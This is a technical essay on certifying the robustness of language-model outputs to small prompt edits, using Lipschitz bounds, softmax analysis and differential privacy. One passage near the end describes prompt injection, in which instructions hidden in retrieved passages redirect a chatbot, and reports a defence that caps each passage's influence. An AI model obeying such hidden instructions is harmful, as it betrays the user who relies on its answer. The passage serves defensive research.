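KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose two successive edits lower the probability of answer A from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.1. The KL divergences of the two steps, each taken from the earlier prompt to the later one, are 0.144 and 0.092 nats, which add up to 0.236. The divergence from the first prompt to the last is 0.511. The gap can be much larger. Suppose one edit lowers the probability of some reply from 0.001 to one in a million, and the next lowers it to e^(−1000), which is an ordinary probability for a text of a thousand tokens. The steps have divergences of about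 0.006 and 0.001 nats, but the direct divergence is 0.99. Starting from a rarer reply and shrinking the other two probabilities to match can make the direct divergence arbitrarily large while each step stays below 0.01, so no fixed multiple of the one-edit bound limits the divergence after two edits.

A KL bound on single edits can still limit the shift from several edits if we first convert it to a bound on total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, 0.01 nats per edit allows a total variation of at most about 0.071 per edit, and so at most about 0.35 for five edits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is easier to extend because its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so k edits multiply the permitted divergence by at most k².

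### From logits to probabilities

Whether a language model meets such a condition depends on how far an edit moves its logits, the scores that the softmax formula turns into probabilities. The logarithm of a token's probability at temperature T is

ln p_i = z_i / T − ln Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose an edit moves every logit by at most Δ. Then z_i / T moves by at most Δ/T. Every term of the sum changes by a factor between e^(−Δ/T) and e^(Δ/T), so the whole sum does too, and its logarithm also moves by at most Δ/T. Adding the two bounds, the log-probability of each token moves by at most 2Δ/T. With Δ = 0.05 and T = 1 this is 0.1, so no token becomes more than about 10.5% more likely or 9.5% less likely, and the maximum divergence between the two next-token distributions is at most 0.1.

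The limit on total variation is tighter. In the worst case, the edit raises the logits of one group of tokens by Δ and lowers all the others by Δ. That multiplies the odds of the first group by e^(2Δ/T), which can change its probability by at most tanh(Δ/(2T)), or 0.025 in the example. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves a related bound. At temperature 1, the largest change in any one probability is at most half the largest change in any logit, and the same factor of one half holds for other standard ways of measuring the two changes. In the paper's experiments on the softmax steps inside the language models GPT-2 and Qwen3, the ratio of probability change to logit change reached 0.4999 and 0.4995, so there is almost no room for a smaller constant.

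In the triage example, the typo lowers the logit of A by 0.15 and raises that of B by 0.41, both relative to C. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can shift all the changes by a constant that makes the largest absolute change as small as possible, which gives Δ = 0.28. The formulas then bound the maximum divergence by 0.56 and the total variation by 0.14. The actual values are 0.41 and 0.10.

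The bound applies to a single token. Over a reply of 100 tokens, an allowance of 0.1 per token can add up to 10, which would change the probability of the reply by a factor of about 22,000.

### Temperatures near zero

Since the temperature divides Δ, the guarantee weakens as the temperature falls. For Δ = 0.05:

| Temperature | Largest change in a token's log-probability | Largest total variation |
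| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99 |

At temperature 0 the system takes the token with the highest logit, so the total variation for that token is either 0 or 1. The choice can't change if the top token leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ, but it may if the lead is smaller. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) state the same kind of rule for image classifiers in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. If a network is K-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, no input change of length up to α can alter its top label when the lead exceeds √2 · K · α. The factor is √2 rather than 2 because the condition limits how far the whole logit vector moves, so two logits can't both move by the full amount. In the triage example, A leads B by 1.25 and 2Δ is 0.56, so the typo can't change the greedy choice. When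 two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, their logits differ by only 0.04, and a Δ just above 0.02 is enough to swap them.

The values in the table are so poor at low temperature because they are calculated without using the top token's lead. If the lead m is known and exceeds 2Δ, the probability of drawing any other token is at most (V − 1) · e^(−(m − 2Δ)/T) on both prompts, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the total variation can't exceed this bound. For triage at temperature 0.1, with three possible answers, the bound is about 0.002. At low temperature, a generator is therefore very stable when one token has a clear lead but very unstable at near-ties, and a single L for all prompts has to allow for the near-ties. Long replies contain many near-ties, which is how the Thinking Machines replies about Feynman could diverge with no change to the prompt.

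### What researchers have proved about transformers

A usable Δ has to be derived from the network. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector (an embedding) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. If the network is K-Lipschitz from embeddings to logits, moving the embeddings by a distance s moves the logits by at most Ks. This distance is a poor measure of edits. Replacing a token changes one vector, but inserting one shifts every later token by a position, so most of the prompt differs when compared position by position.

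The standard way to bound K is to bound each layer's constant and multiply the bounds. For multiplication by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, note that computing the exact constant of a whole network is NP-hard even for networks much simpler than transformers. Li and colleagues warn that the product of the layer bounds is likely to be very loose for networks with many layers. Transformers add a further difficulty because each layer adds its input to its result. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) explains that a step x + h(x) can have a constant as large as 1 + L if h has constant L. With L = 1, the bound doubles at every step and reaches about 17 million after 24 steps.

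Attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no constant to multiply. It replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights come from a softmax over dot products, which measure how well two vectors align. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation isn't Lipschitz if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. To see why, suppose the inputs are single numbers instead of vectors, and the input at one position is 0. Its dot product with every input is 0, so all the weights are equal and the output is the plain average. If that 0 changes slightly, the weights shift towards some inputs and away from others, and the output changes at a rate that grows with the variance of the inputs. With inputs of −1, 0 and 1 (and the learned factor set to 1), the output changes exactly as fast as the input. With −10, 0 and 10 it changes 67 times as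 fast, and with −100, 0 and 100 about 6,700 times. Because the variance can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant covers every case.

The same paper proposes a replacement, L2 attention, which computes the weights from squared distances between vectors instead of dot products and has a provable bound for any input. Kim and colleagues tested it on predicting text character by character. The best ordinary transformer reached a loss of 1.017, and the best L2 version, which had more layers, reached 1.008. Dividing each attention block by its bound, so that it could never magnify a change, gave a slightly higher best loss of 1.029. The increase is small, but the constraint applied to the attention blocks and not to the network as a whole.

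Real transformers don't receive arbitrarily large inputs, since normalization layers rescale the vectors before attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out what follows. For masked attention, the kind in text generators, where each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, the constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n),

where n is the number of tokens, R is the largest length of an input vector, and ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are the spectral norms of two matrices that the model has learned. For a fixed R the bound grows like √n, so a prompt a hundred times longer has a bound ten times higher. On passages from *Alice in Wonderland* of up to 100 tokens, the actual constant of attention layers in BERT, an older language model from Google, grew more slowly, roughly like the fourth root of n. Inputs that the researchers constructed to be difficult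 did reach the √n rate. The pretrained GPT-2 sometimes exceeded it, apparently because longer inputs there also had larger vectors.

A Lipschitz condition is of little use if its constant is enormous, as Kim and colleagues cautioned about bounding the inputs. Measurements by Castin and colleagues on GPT-2 and BERT suggest that ‖A‖R² is at least 100. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and a prompt of 100 tokens, the formula gives a constant of about 1,700 for a single attention operation. For twelve in sequence, the constants would multiply to around 10^39, before counting the rest of the network.

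Another approach is to build the bound in during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, replaced the sum x + h(x) with a weighted average of x and h(x), rescaled the attention scores and removed the normalization layers. A small model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, kept its constant below 2 and reached a lower loss than a standard baseline, although they concede that the baseline may not have been well tuned. At 145 million parameters, on text from the internet, the price was much higher:

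| Model | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy at predicting the next token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% |
| Strictest caps | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser caps | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Loosest caps, four times the training text | 10^264 | 39.5% |

The true constants may be far below these bounds. On a large batch of text, the largest number inside the model with the 10^264 bound was 160, against 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the first model was far from its worst case. But a guarantee can rely only on the bound, and even a bound of 10 is too weak for prompts. Training keeps the root-mean-square size of each embedding at 1 or less, so swapping one token for another can move its vector by up to 2. A bound of 10 then allows the logits to move by 20 in root-mean-square terms, and single logits by more, while the example above needed 0.05.

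Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the components rather than the constraint. Anil and colleagues proved that a network with capped matrices and the usual ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) can't represent the absolute value function, even though that function is 1-Lipschitz. They also proved that units which sort their inputs remove this limitation. Newer designs have made progress mostly outside language. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes certified image classifiers with a billion parameters, but it replaces attention with a simpler operation that shifts parts of the image. *LipSSM* (2026) describes a state-space model, a different kind of sequence model, with a guaranteed constant of at most 1. A search for the worst inputs and weights never exceeded that limit. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) mentions a new attention layer with a constant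 of 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of research, concludes that nobody seems to have certified a transformer against changes as large as convolutional image networks can withstand. It describes Lipschitz transformers as more useful for stable training than for certification.

### One edit that should change the reply

A good language model has to respond sharply to some small changes in its prompt. Suppose a triage prompt includes the sentence "The patient is breathing normally", and "not" is inserted before "breathing". If d counts changed words, the distance is 1. A good generator might raise the probability of "see a doctor today" from 0.1 to 0.95, so L must be at least 0.85. The same L would let a harmless misspelling of one word shift the distribution by up to 0.85. Setting L to 0.02 would prevent that, but it would also force the generator to give almost the same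 advice whether or not the patient is breathing normally. No value of L suits both edits, because both have distance 1.

A natural choice is for d to measure meaning, so that a misspelling counts as a small change and adding "not" as a large one. Dwork and colleagues needed a similar distance between people, and called access to a suitable one among the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagined that a regulator might impose the distance or a civil rights organization propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. For text, one could assign larger distances to some edits than to others, which keeps the chain argument intact. But a word's importance depends on its context. For example, adding "or not" after "I don't know whether to see a doctor" doesn't change the meaning. A distance computed by a second neural network can take context into account, but the guarantee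 then depends on that network, and is worthless wherever the network puts "breathing" and "not breathing" close together.

A Lipschitz condition can conflict with thresholds even when a perfect judge of meaning sets the distances. Suppose the prompt gives a temperature, and a clinician decides that a difference of 0.1 degrees is a distance of 0.01. With L = 1 in total variation, the output distribution can shift by at most 0.01 for each 0.1 degrees, and so by at most 0.2 over the twenty steps from 37.0 to 39.0. A generator that satisfies this condition can't send every patient at 38.0 or above to a doctor and nobody below. The clinician could declare 37.9 and 38.0 to be far apart, but then the triage rule would be built into d.

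The alternative is to go back to the template and leave meaning-changing edits out of B(x). Thresholds are then no problem, since B(x) can include misspellings and exclude changes to the numbers. But somebody has to decide, prompt by prompt, which edits to exclude. The chain argument also fails whenever a chain passes through an excluded prompt, and proving the bound for all of B(x) becomes harder if no simple rule defines the set. Users get no guarantee about the excluded edits, which an attacker can still use.

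Neither repair rules out a generator that ignores "not", because such a generator satisfies the condition, as does one that gives every patient the same answer. A tester who wants to rule these out needs a separate lower bound, for example that the total variation be at least 0.5 on a list of prompt pairs whose answers should differ.

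## How far does the analogy with differential privacy go?

Differential privacy is the best-developed theory of randomized procedures whose output distribution changes very little when the input changes slightly. It is usually applied to a database with one record per person. If a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have diabetes, anyone who knows the diagnosis of every patient but one can work out the last by subtraction. If the hospital first adds enough random noise to the number, any published figure is almost equally likely whether or not that patient has diabetes. Researchers have spent two decades working out how much noise this takes and how the protection weakens with repeated use. Most of that mathematics applies unchanged to text generators, but a prompt serves a different purpose from a database, which limits how useful the results are.

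### Neighbouring databases, neighbouring prompts

A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring databases x and x' and any set S of outputs,

Pr(M(x') in S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x) in S) + δ.

Databases are neighbours if they differ in a single record, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. To turn this into a statement about robustness, read "prompt" for "database" and "text generator" for M, and call two prompts neighbours if a permitted change leads from one to the other. The condition becomes

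P_x'(S) ≤ e^ε · P_x(S) + δ for every x' in B(x) and every set S of replies.

Setting ε = 0 makes the factor e^ε equal to 1, so no event's probability can rise by more than δ. None can fall by more than δ either, because the complement of the event would then rise too far. This is a total variation bound of δ. Setting δ = 0 leaves only the factor, so if the inequality holds in both directions, the maximum divergence is at most ε. Other pairs combine an additive allowance with a multiplicative one. For a given ε, the smallest δ that works is

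Σ_y max(0, P_x'(y) − e^ε · P_x(y)).

The typo in the triage example meets the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.10, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.056, and with ε = 0.41 and δ = 0, so a value of ε means little unless δ is also given.

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, argue that the two fields have been using the same definition. If their robustness condition for randomized classifiers exempts no inputs and uses the Rényi divergence for D, it requires any two inputs within distance α to have output distributions at most r apart. Rényi differential privacy, a later variant of the original definition, has the same requirement. The formula does not mention people or secrets, and Pinot and colleagues note that one can define Rényi privacy for a task in which privacy has no obvious meaning. They expected privacy noise to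 serve as a defence against adversarial examples and attacks on classifiers to serve as tests of privacy.

Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring databases, however odd, whereas the robustness condition in the 2019 paper covers only inputs that the data distribution produces.

A differential privacy guarantee also depends on which inputs count as neighbours. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) treats two collections of prompts as neighbours if they differ only in that one contains an extra prompt. Under local differential privacy, where people randomize their own text before sharing it, every document is a neighbour of every other. Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes (2025), in *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, point out that this forces people to accept a large ε. A chatbot held to the same definition with a small ε would have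 to give nearly the same replies to unrelated questions.

### A budget that grows with distance

Metric differential privacy avoids this problem by letting the permitted factor grow with the distance between the inputs:

Pr(M(x') in S) ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x')) · Pr(M(x) in S) for all x, x' and S.

This is the Lipschitz condition with the maximum divergence for D and ε for L. Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015), in *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, call their version Lipschitz privacy, which requires the log-probability of every set of outputs to be ε-Lipschitz in the input. For inputs within distance α of each other, this implies ordinary differential privacy with αε in place of ε. For example, with ε = 0.1 per edited character, five edits can change the probability of any set of replies by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

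The exponential mechanism, which privacy researchers often use, has the same form as the softmax. It gives each possible output a score and draws outputs with probability proportional to e raised to a multiple of the score. A language model does this for every token, with the logits as scores and 1/T as the multiple. If an edit changes each logit by at most Δ, each token is differentially private with ε = 2Δ/T, which is the softmax bound from the last section. Koufogiannis and colleagues omit the factor of 2. This is correct for noise added to a number, where the normalizing sum is the same for every input, but the factor is necessary for a softmax because its sum changes with the prompt.

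### How PixelDP gets from noise to a certified label

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used privacy noise to protect image classifiers. Their method, PixelDP, treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbours if the distance between them is at most α.

The designer first adds a noise layer to the network, a step that adds random numbers to the values passing through it. With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation has to be

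σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · K · α / ε,

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the noise and ε is at most 1. If the noise goes straight onto the pixels, K is 1. For ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, σ is then about 0.25, which is a lot for pixels that run from 0 to 1.

The rest of the network receives only the noisy values, so its output is as private as they are. This is called the post-processing property in the privacy literature, and the data-processing inequality rests on the same argument. The argument fails if any connection in the network bypasses the noise. Because of post-processing, the designer has to bound only the few layers before the noise and doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. For their largest test, Lecuyer and colleagues put the noise in a small separate network that reproduces its input, and placed that network in front of an existing classifier,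 Inception.

The classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1, which now varies from run to run. The privacy condition limits how far the expected score of any label k can move:

E[score_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[score_k(x')] + δ.

The proof uses the fact that the expected score is the area under the curve Pr(score > t) for t from 0 to 1. "The score exceeds t" is an event, so the privacy condition applies to it at each t. Integrating the resulting inequality over t gives the bound.

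The classifier returns the label with the highest expected score. After an attack, a top label with expected score p still has at least (p − δ)/e^ε, and a rival with expected score q has at most e^ε · q + δ. The top label can't change if the first number is larger than the second, which works out as

p > e^(2ε) · q + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

With scores of 0.7 and 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this holds for ε up to 0.52. Nobody can compute the expected scores exactly, so PixelDP averages many noisy runs and uses the ends of a confidence interval in place of p and q. After 300 runs with three labels, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.09 on either side of each average, and the largest ε that passes falls to 0.27. At a fixed noise level, the certificate then covers a change half as large.

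On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PixelDP lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 77.5% to 69%. It certified the correct label for 60% of the test images against changes of Euclidean length up to 0.1. Spread evenly over the 268,203 numbers in one image, a change of length 0.1 alters each number by about 0.0002, far less than 0.004, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

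This construction is useful for text generators because it adds noise only once, to the input. By post-processing, the bound covers the whole reply, however long it is.

### Adding up over 500 tokens

If the bound applies to the sampling of each token instead, it gets worse with every token. Suppose an edit changes the log-probability of every next token by at most 0.1, as in the softmax example with Δ = 0.05, and the reply has 500 tokens. By the simplest composition theorem, an ε₁-private procedure followed by an ε₂-private one on the same data is (ε₁ + ε₂)-private. The whole reply therefore has ε = 500 × 0.1 = 50, which lets the probability of a reply change by a factor of up to 5 × 10^21.

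This overstates the typical shift. In the worst case, a single token is like a coin toss that gives heads with probability 0.525 on one prompt and 0.475 on the other, a ratio of about e^0.1. Each head raises the log-ratio of the reply's probabilities on the two prompts by 0.1, and each tail lowers it by 0.1. The log-ratio reaches 50 only if all 500 tosses are heads, which has a probability of about 10^(−140) even on the first prompt. A typical reply on the first prompt has about 262 heads and 238 tails, so its log-ratio is about 2.4.

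Advanced composition uses this cancellation. It leaves out the replies with extreme log-ratios, whose total probability is at most δ, and bounds the rest. For n tokens with ε₀ each,

ε = n · ε₀ · (e^(ε₀) − 1) + ε₀ · √(2n · ln(1/δ)).

*Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how much privacy loss each token can have while the whole reply stays within a set ε. With n = 500, ε₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 5.3 and the second is 10.7, so ε is about 16.

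The KL divergence is an average of the log-ratio, so positive and negative values partly cancel. For one coin toss it is 0.1 × (0.525 − 0.475) = 0.005 nats, and no token that meets the 0.1 bound can exceed this. The tokens' divergences add up, so the total for a 500-token reply is at most 2.5 nats. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) adds up Rényi divergences in the same way to bound the privacy loss of long generated texts.

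The coin also gives the exact worst case. No test distinguishes the two prompts better than counting heads, so it is enough to compare two binomial distributions. The table shows the guarantee from each way of adding up, including for a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million on the original prompt.

| Way of adding up | Result for 500 tokens | Largest total variation | Highest probability of the harmful reply |
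| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple addition | ε = 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced composition | ε ≈ 16, δ = 0.00001 | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 2.5 nats | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Exact worst case | two binomial distributions | 0.74 | 0.006 |

All four rows describe the same generator under the same per-token bound. The two values of ε guarantee nothing about this reply, while the exact calculation limits its probability to 6 in 1,000. A total variation of 0.74 is still a weak guarantee, and all these figures assume a per-token bound that no one has proved for a large language model.

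### Systems that cap the influence of part of a prompt

Several recent systems enforce such a bound while the model writes. They exist because prompts often contain text that the reply should not reveal.

*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) starts with a document in which someone has labelled the sensitive tokens and sorted them into groups, such as names or dates. For each new token, the system runs the model once without any sensitive tokens and once for each group with only that group restored. It mixes each group's distribution with the one from the run without sensitive tokens, giving the group the largest weight that keeps the Rényi divergence of order 2 below a cap, and draws the token from the average of the mixtures. In the paper's experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters paraphrased cases from the European Court of Human Rights in up to 900 tokens, with caps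 between 0.01 and 0.10 per token. Over a whole paraphrase, this gave ε between 16 and 66 at δ = 0.001. Converting a Rényi bound of order 2 into an (ε, δ) guarantee adds ln(1/δ), so 6.9 of that ε comes from the conversion, regardless of the paraphrase's length.

That is still far better than DP-Prompt, an older method that clips the logits to a fixed range and then samples as usual. Its ε for a reply of n tokens is 2 · n · w / T, where w is the width of the range. This is the softmax bound with Δ = w, summed over the tokens. With w = 50, T = 0.75 and 900 tokens, ε is 120,000. Narrowing the range to 5 lowers ε to 12,000, but the text becomes gibberish.

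*Private PoEtry* and *InvisibleInk* protect whole pieces of text within a prompt. *Private PoEtry*, by Romijnders and colleagues, protects the worked examples in a prompt used for in-context learning. It calls the model separately with each example, clips the resulting log-probabilities, adds them up, and samples from the total with a fixed amount of randomness, so no single example can move any score by more than the clipping limit. *InvisibleInk*, by Vinod and colleagues, generates new documents that resemble a set of private ones. It compares the model's logits with and without each private document, clips the differences, and adds their average to the logits computed without private text.

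| System | What may change | Guarantee | Result | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thareja and colleagues, paraphrasing | One group of labelled tokens, present or absent | ε = 16 to 66, δ = 0.001 | Perplexity 1.42 to 1.46 | 1.03 with the full document, 1.46 with the labelled tokens removed |
| Romijnders and colleagues, sorting texts by topic or type | One of 8 examples | ε = 4 | Accuracy 86.3%, 87.3% and 78.9% on three tasks | 87.5%, 89.9% and 80.5% without privacy |
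| Romijnders and colleagues, naming images | One of 8 examples | ε = 1 | Accuracy 53.7% | 89.1% without privacy |
| Vinod and colleagues, hospital notes | One private document | ε = 10, δ = 0.000001 | Similarity to real notes 71% to 74% | 68.6% with no private documents |

Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts the original document token by token, and 1 is perfect. Privacy reduces performance only slightly in the classification tasks, but those require one choice from a short list of labels, so the loss doesn't build up over a long reply.

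Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DP-MIND*, add the noise to the input instead, much as PixelDP does. A program on the user's computer perturbs the embedding of every word and replaces the word with the one whose embedding is nearest the result. The outside model reads this garbled text in chunks, takes notes and answers the question from the notes. By post-processing, the notes and the answer are as private as the garbled text, even though the contexts run to 1.8 million tokens. The guarantee is of the metric kind, so the ε of 6 to 8 multiplies a distance between embeddings and can't be compared with the values in the table. At ε = 6, the probability of a given replacement can differ by a factor of up to 1.8 between two words that are 0.1 apart, and by a factor of up to 403 between two words that are 1 apart.

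Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on garbled text. It answered between 39% and 56% of questions correctly at ε = 6, depending on the length of the context, and between 63% and 80% at ε = 8. Each figure is based on 128 questions. The scores also depend on a final repair step, in which the user's own computer looks up the original words and puts them back into the answer. The guarantee covers what the outside company sees, but not the repaired answer. This is sensible for privacy but would be worthless as a robustness guarantee, because the user relies on the repaired answer, and no bound limits how far that answer moves when the document changes.

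### Records should matter little, but prompts have to matter

A differentially private statistic can be accurate because many records contribute to it and no single one is essential. In the image-naming test at ε = 1, accuracy rose from 35% with 4 examples to 54% with 8 and 79% with 20, while accuracy without privacy stayed between 89% and 90%. Each example had the same small influence throughout, but 20 together could outweigh the randomness.

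Prompts seldom have that kind of redundancy, so capping a word's influence comes close to deleting it, as with the "not" in the breathing example. The results in *DP-Fusion* fit this account. The system's perplexity was close to that of deleting the sensitive tokens, and a language model judge preferred its paraphrases to those made from the redacted document only 45% of the time at the strictest cap and 56% at the loosest. When ε is very small, the system falls back on the output without private text, which Vinod and colleagues present as an advantage, and it is one for privacy.

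Meisenbacher and colleagues show how directly the two aims can conflict. They rewrite documents word by word under a fixed total ε, giving less of it to words that reveal more. They score words as more revealing if they are names, nouns or verbs, or if removing them changes the meaning of the sentence. Compared with an equal split, this generally improved privacy but nearly always made the text less useful and less coherent. A robust triage system would need the opposite allocation, so that "fever" could change the answer a great deal while "the" and "please" hardly affected it.

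The analogy works better when someone can mark a part of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Chatbots often read web pages or other documents before they answer, and an attacker can hide instructions in them (prompt injection). Thareja and colleagues tested their system on this problem by treating each retrieved passage as a group and poisoning one of them. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against undefended models, and never when they capped each passage's influence at 0.001, 0.01 or 1.0 per token. A cap of 1.0 per token is far too loose to give a useful bound over a whole reply, so the result at that setting doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks. The cap also limits the influence of honest passages, which the user wants the answer to draw on. And it can't help with a misspelling, because the reply usually depends on the misspelt word.

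### Sampling is not calibrated noise

The designer of a differentially private system first works out how far one record can move the result, then adds enough randomness to hide that effect. A chatbot's sampling has the same mathematical form as the exponential mechanism, but its developers choose the temperature to make the text read well. No one has a useful bound on Δ from which to calculate a temperature, and at temperature 0 there is no randomness.

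*InvisibleInk* reports that in one sample from a small model, adding a private hospital note to the prompt moved over 95% of the logits by no more than about 1. If we clip the rest so that Δ is 1 and sample at temperature 1, the KL divergence can be as large as 0.5 nats per token by the paper's accounting, or 250 nats over 500 tokens. The paper reaches a reasonable figure only by averaging over many private documents, which divides the bound by the square of their number. With eight documents, the bound falls to 3.9 nats. This averaging isn't possible when a user types a single prompt.

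Samplers that discard unlikely tokens can also destroy the guarantee, because the privacy loss is infinite if an edit removes a token from the list of those allowed. Vinod and colleagues avoid this by sampling from a slightly longer list, computed without the private text. To be certified as robust, a generator would need a similar list, one that doesn't depend on the part of the prompt that may change.

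### What a given ε allows

Romijnders and colleagues cite earlier recommendations of ε = 1 but use ε = 4 for their main comparison because previous work did. Vinod and colleagues report most of their results at ε = 10. For the triage generator, these values would allow the probability of C, "stay at home", to rise from 0.1 as follows.

| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest probability of "stay at home" after an edit |
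| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.99996 |

At ε = 4, a permitted edit could turn a generator that usually sends this patient to a doctor today into one that almost always says to stay at home. Privacy researchers accept such values partly because real attacks succeed much less often than the bound allows. Thareja and colleagues had attackers guess sensitive tokens from five candidates, so chance alone gave 20%. The best attack succeeded 63% of the time on unprotected paraphrases and at most 29% of the time on protected ones, although an ε of 16 to 66 would have allowed nearly certain success. Someone could defend a large ε for robustness in the same way, by showing that attacks on the system had failed. But that defence would cover only the attacks the testers had thought of, whereas a bound is meant to cover all permitted edits.

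The value δ carries over more easily. Privacy researchers keep it very small because a procedure that publishes a person's whole record with probability δ can still meet the definition. In a robustness claim, δ is an allowance for new bad replies. With δ = 0.00001, an edit can introduce up to ten harmful replies per million runs even if there were none before, and a buyer can judge whether that is acceptable.

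Each of these figures holds for a fixed number of replies, but chatbot users can request as many replies as they like, and an attacker needs only one bad reply. If an edit shifts the distribution of a single reply by 0.01 in total variation, the distribution of 100 independent replies can shift by as much as 0.63. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) avoids this problem by assuming that each client asks a single question.

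## Should the shift be measured by word, by whole reply or by meaning?

P_x assigns a probability to every whole reply, so the template compares whole replies by default. A tester can also compare next-token probabilities, or group replies by meaning and compare how often each meaning occurs. The choice can determine whether a generator counts as robust, because the same edit can cause the largest possible shift on one measure and none on another.

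### How a reply's KL divergence splits into tokens

For the KL divergence, an exact formula called the chain rule connects tokens to replies. Let y_<t be the part of the reply before token t. Then

KL(P_x ‖ P_x') = Σ_t E[ KL( p(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | x', y_<t) ) ],

where E is the average over the prefixes y_<t that the model writes on the original prompt x. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio between the two prompts is a sum over tokens as well. The term for token t depends only on the reply up to that token. Everything later sums out, since its probabilities add up to one, and this leaves the average divergence between the two next-token distributions.

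Both of those distributions follow the same prefix, so the rule counts only the effect an edit still has once the earlier tokens are fixed. Suppose the triage model adds a second token after its letter. After A, the second token is "call" or "visit" with equal probability on the original prompt, but "call" 57% of the time on the misspelt prompt. After B or C, the typo does not affect the second token. The letter contributes 0.027 nats, as before. The second token contributes 0.0099 nats, but only in the 70% of replies that begin with A, so the total is 0.034. In the other direction, the prefixes come from the misspelt prompt, where 60% of replies begin with A, and the total is 0.035.

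*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the chain rule determines which distribution the prefixes must come from. If a tester adds up token divergences along some other text, such as a reference answer written by a doctor, the total isn't the KL divergence between the two distributions of replies.

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) handles differences in reply length by treating the end symbol as a token, so an edit that only makes the model stop sooner also adds to the divergence. The rule also covers infinite values, as *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) notes, so an edit that rules out a single token is enough to make the divergence of the whole reply infinite.

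### Why long replies fail a fixed threshold

Total variation has no such formula, but an example shows how it grows with length. Suppose each token of a reply is an independent choice between two options. The model picks each option half the time on the original prompt, and a typo changes the probabilities to 57% and 43%. The KL divergence is about 0.01 nats per token, so by the chain rule it is about 0.01 times the number of tokens for the whole reply.

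Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event. Here, that event is that the option the typo makes more likely appears more than a certain number of times. In 500 tokens, that option appears about 250 times on the original prompt and 285 times on the misspelt one, with a standard deviation of about 11 in both cases. It appears more than 267 times in about 6% of replies to the original prompt and 94% of replies to the misspelt one, so the total variation is 0.88.

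| Tokens in the reply | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 500 | 4.9 | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 20 | above 0.99 |

A fixed threshold on whole replies therefore penalizes longer replies. With r = 0.4, this generator passes if it stops after 50 tokens and fails if it goes on to 500, although the typo affects each token equally in both cases. To keep the shift within 0.1 over 500 tokens, the typo could move the probability of each choice only from 50% to about 50.6%. A developer could pass the test by making the model's replies shorter. The measure also saturates, so at 2,000 tokens the typo scores almost the same as a change of subject would.

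*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training text generators with total variation instead of KL divergence, proves that the total variation between whole replies is at most the expected sum of the total variations between next tokens. The bound follows from drawing the two replies together, token by token, so that they match as often as possible. While they agree, the probability that they differ at the next token equals the total variation there, so the chance that they ever differ is at most the expected sum of those probabilities. In the example, the sum passes 1 at the fifteenth token, where the true value is only 0.21. The sum grows in proportion to the length, while the true value grows roughly with its square root, so over 500 such tokens the sum is about 28 times too high even for a tiny shift per token.

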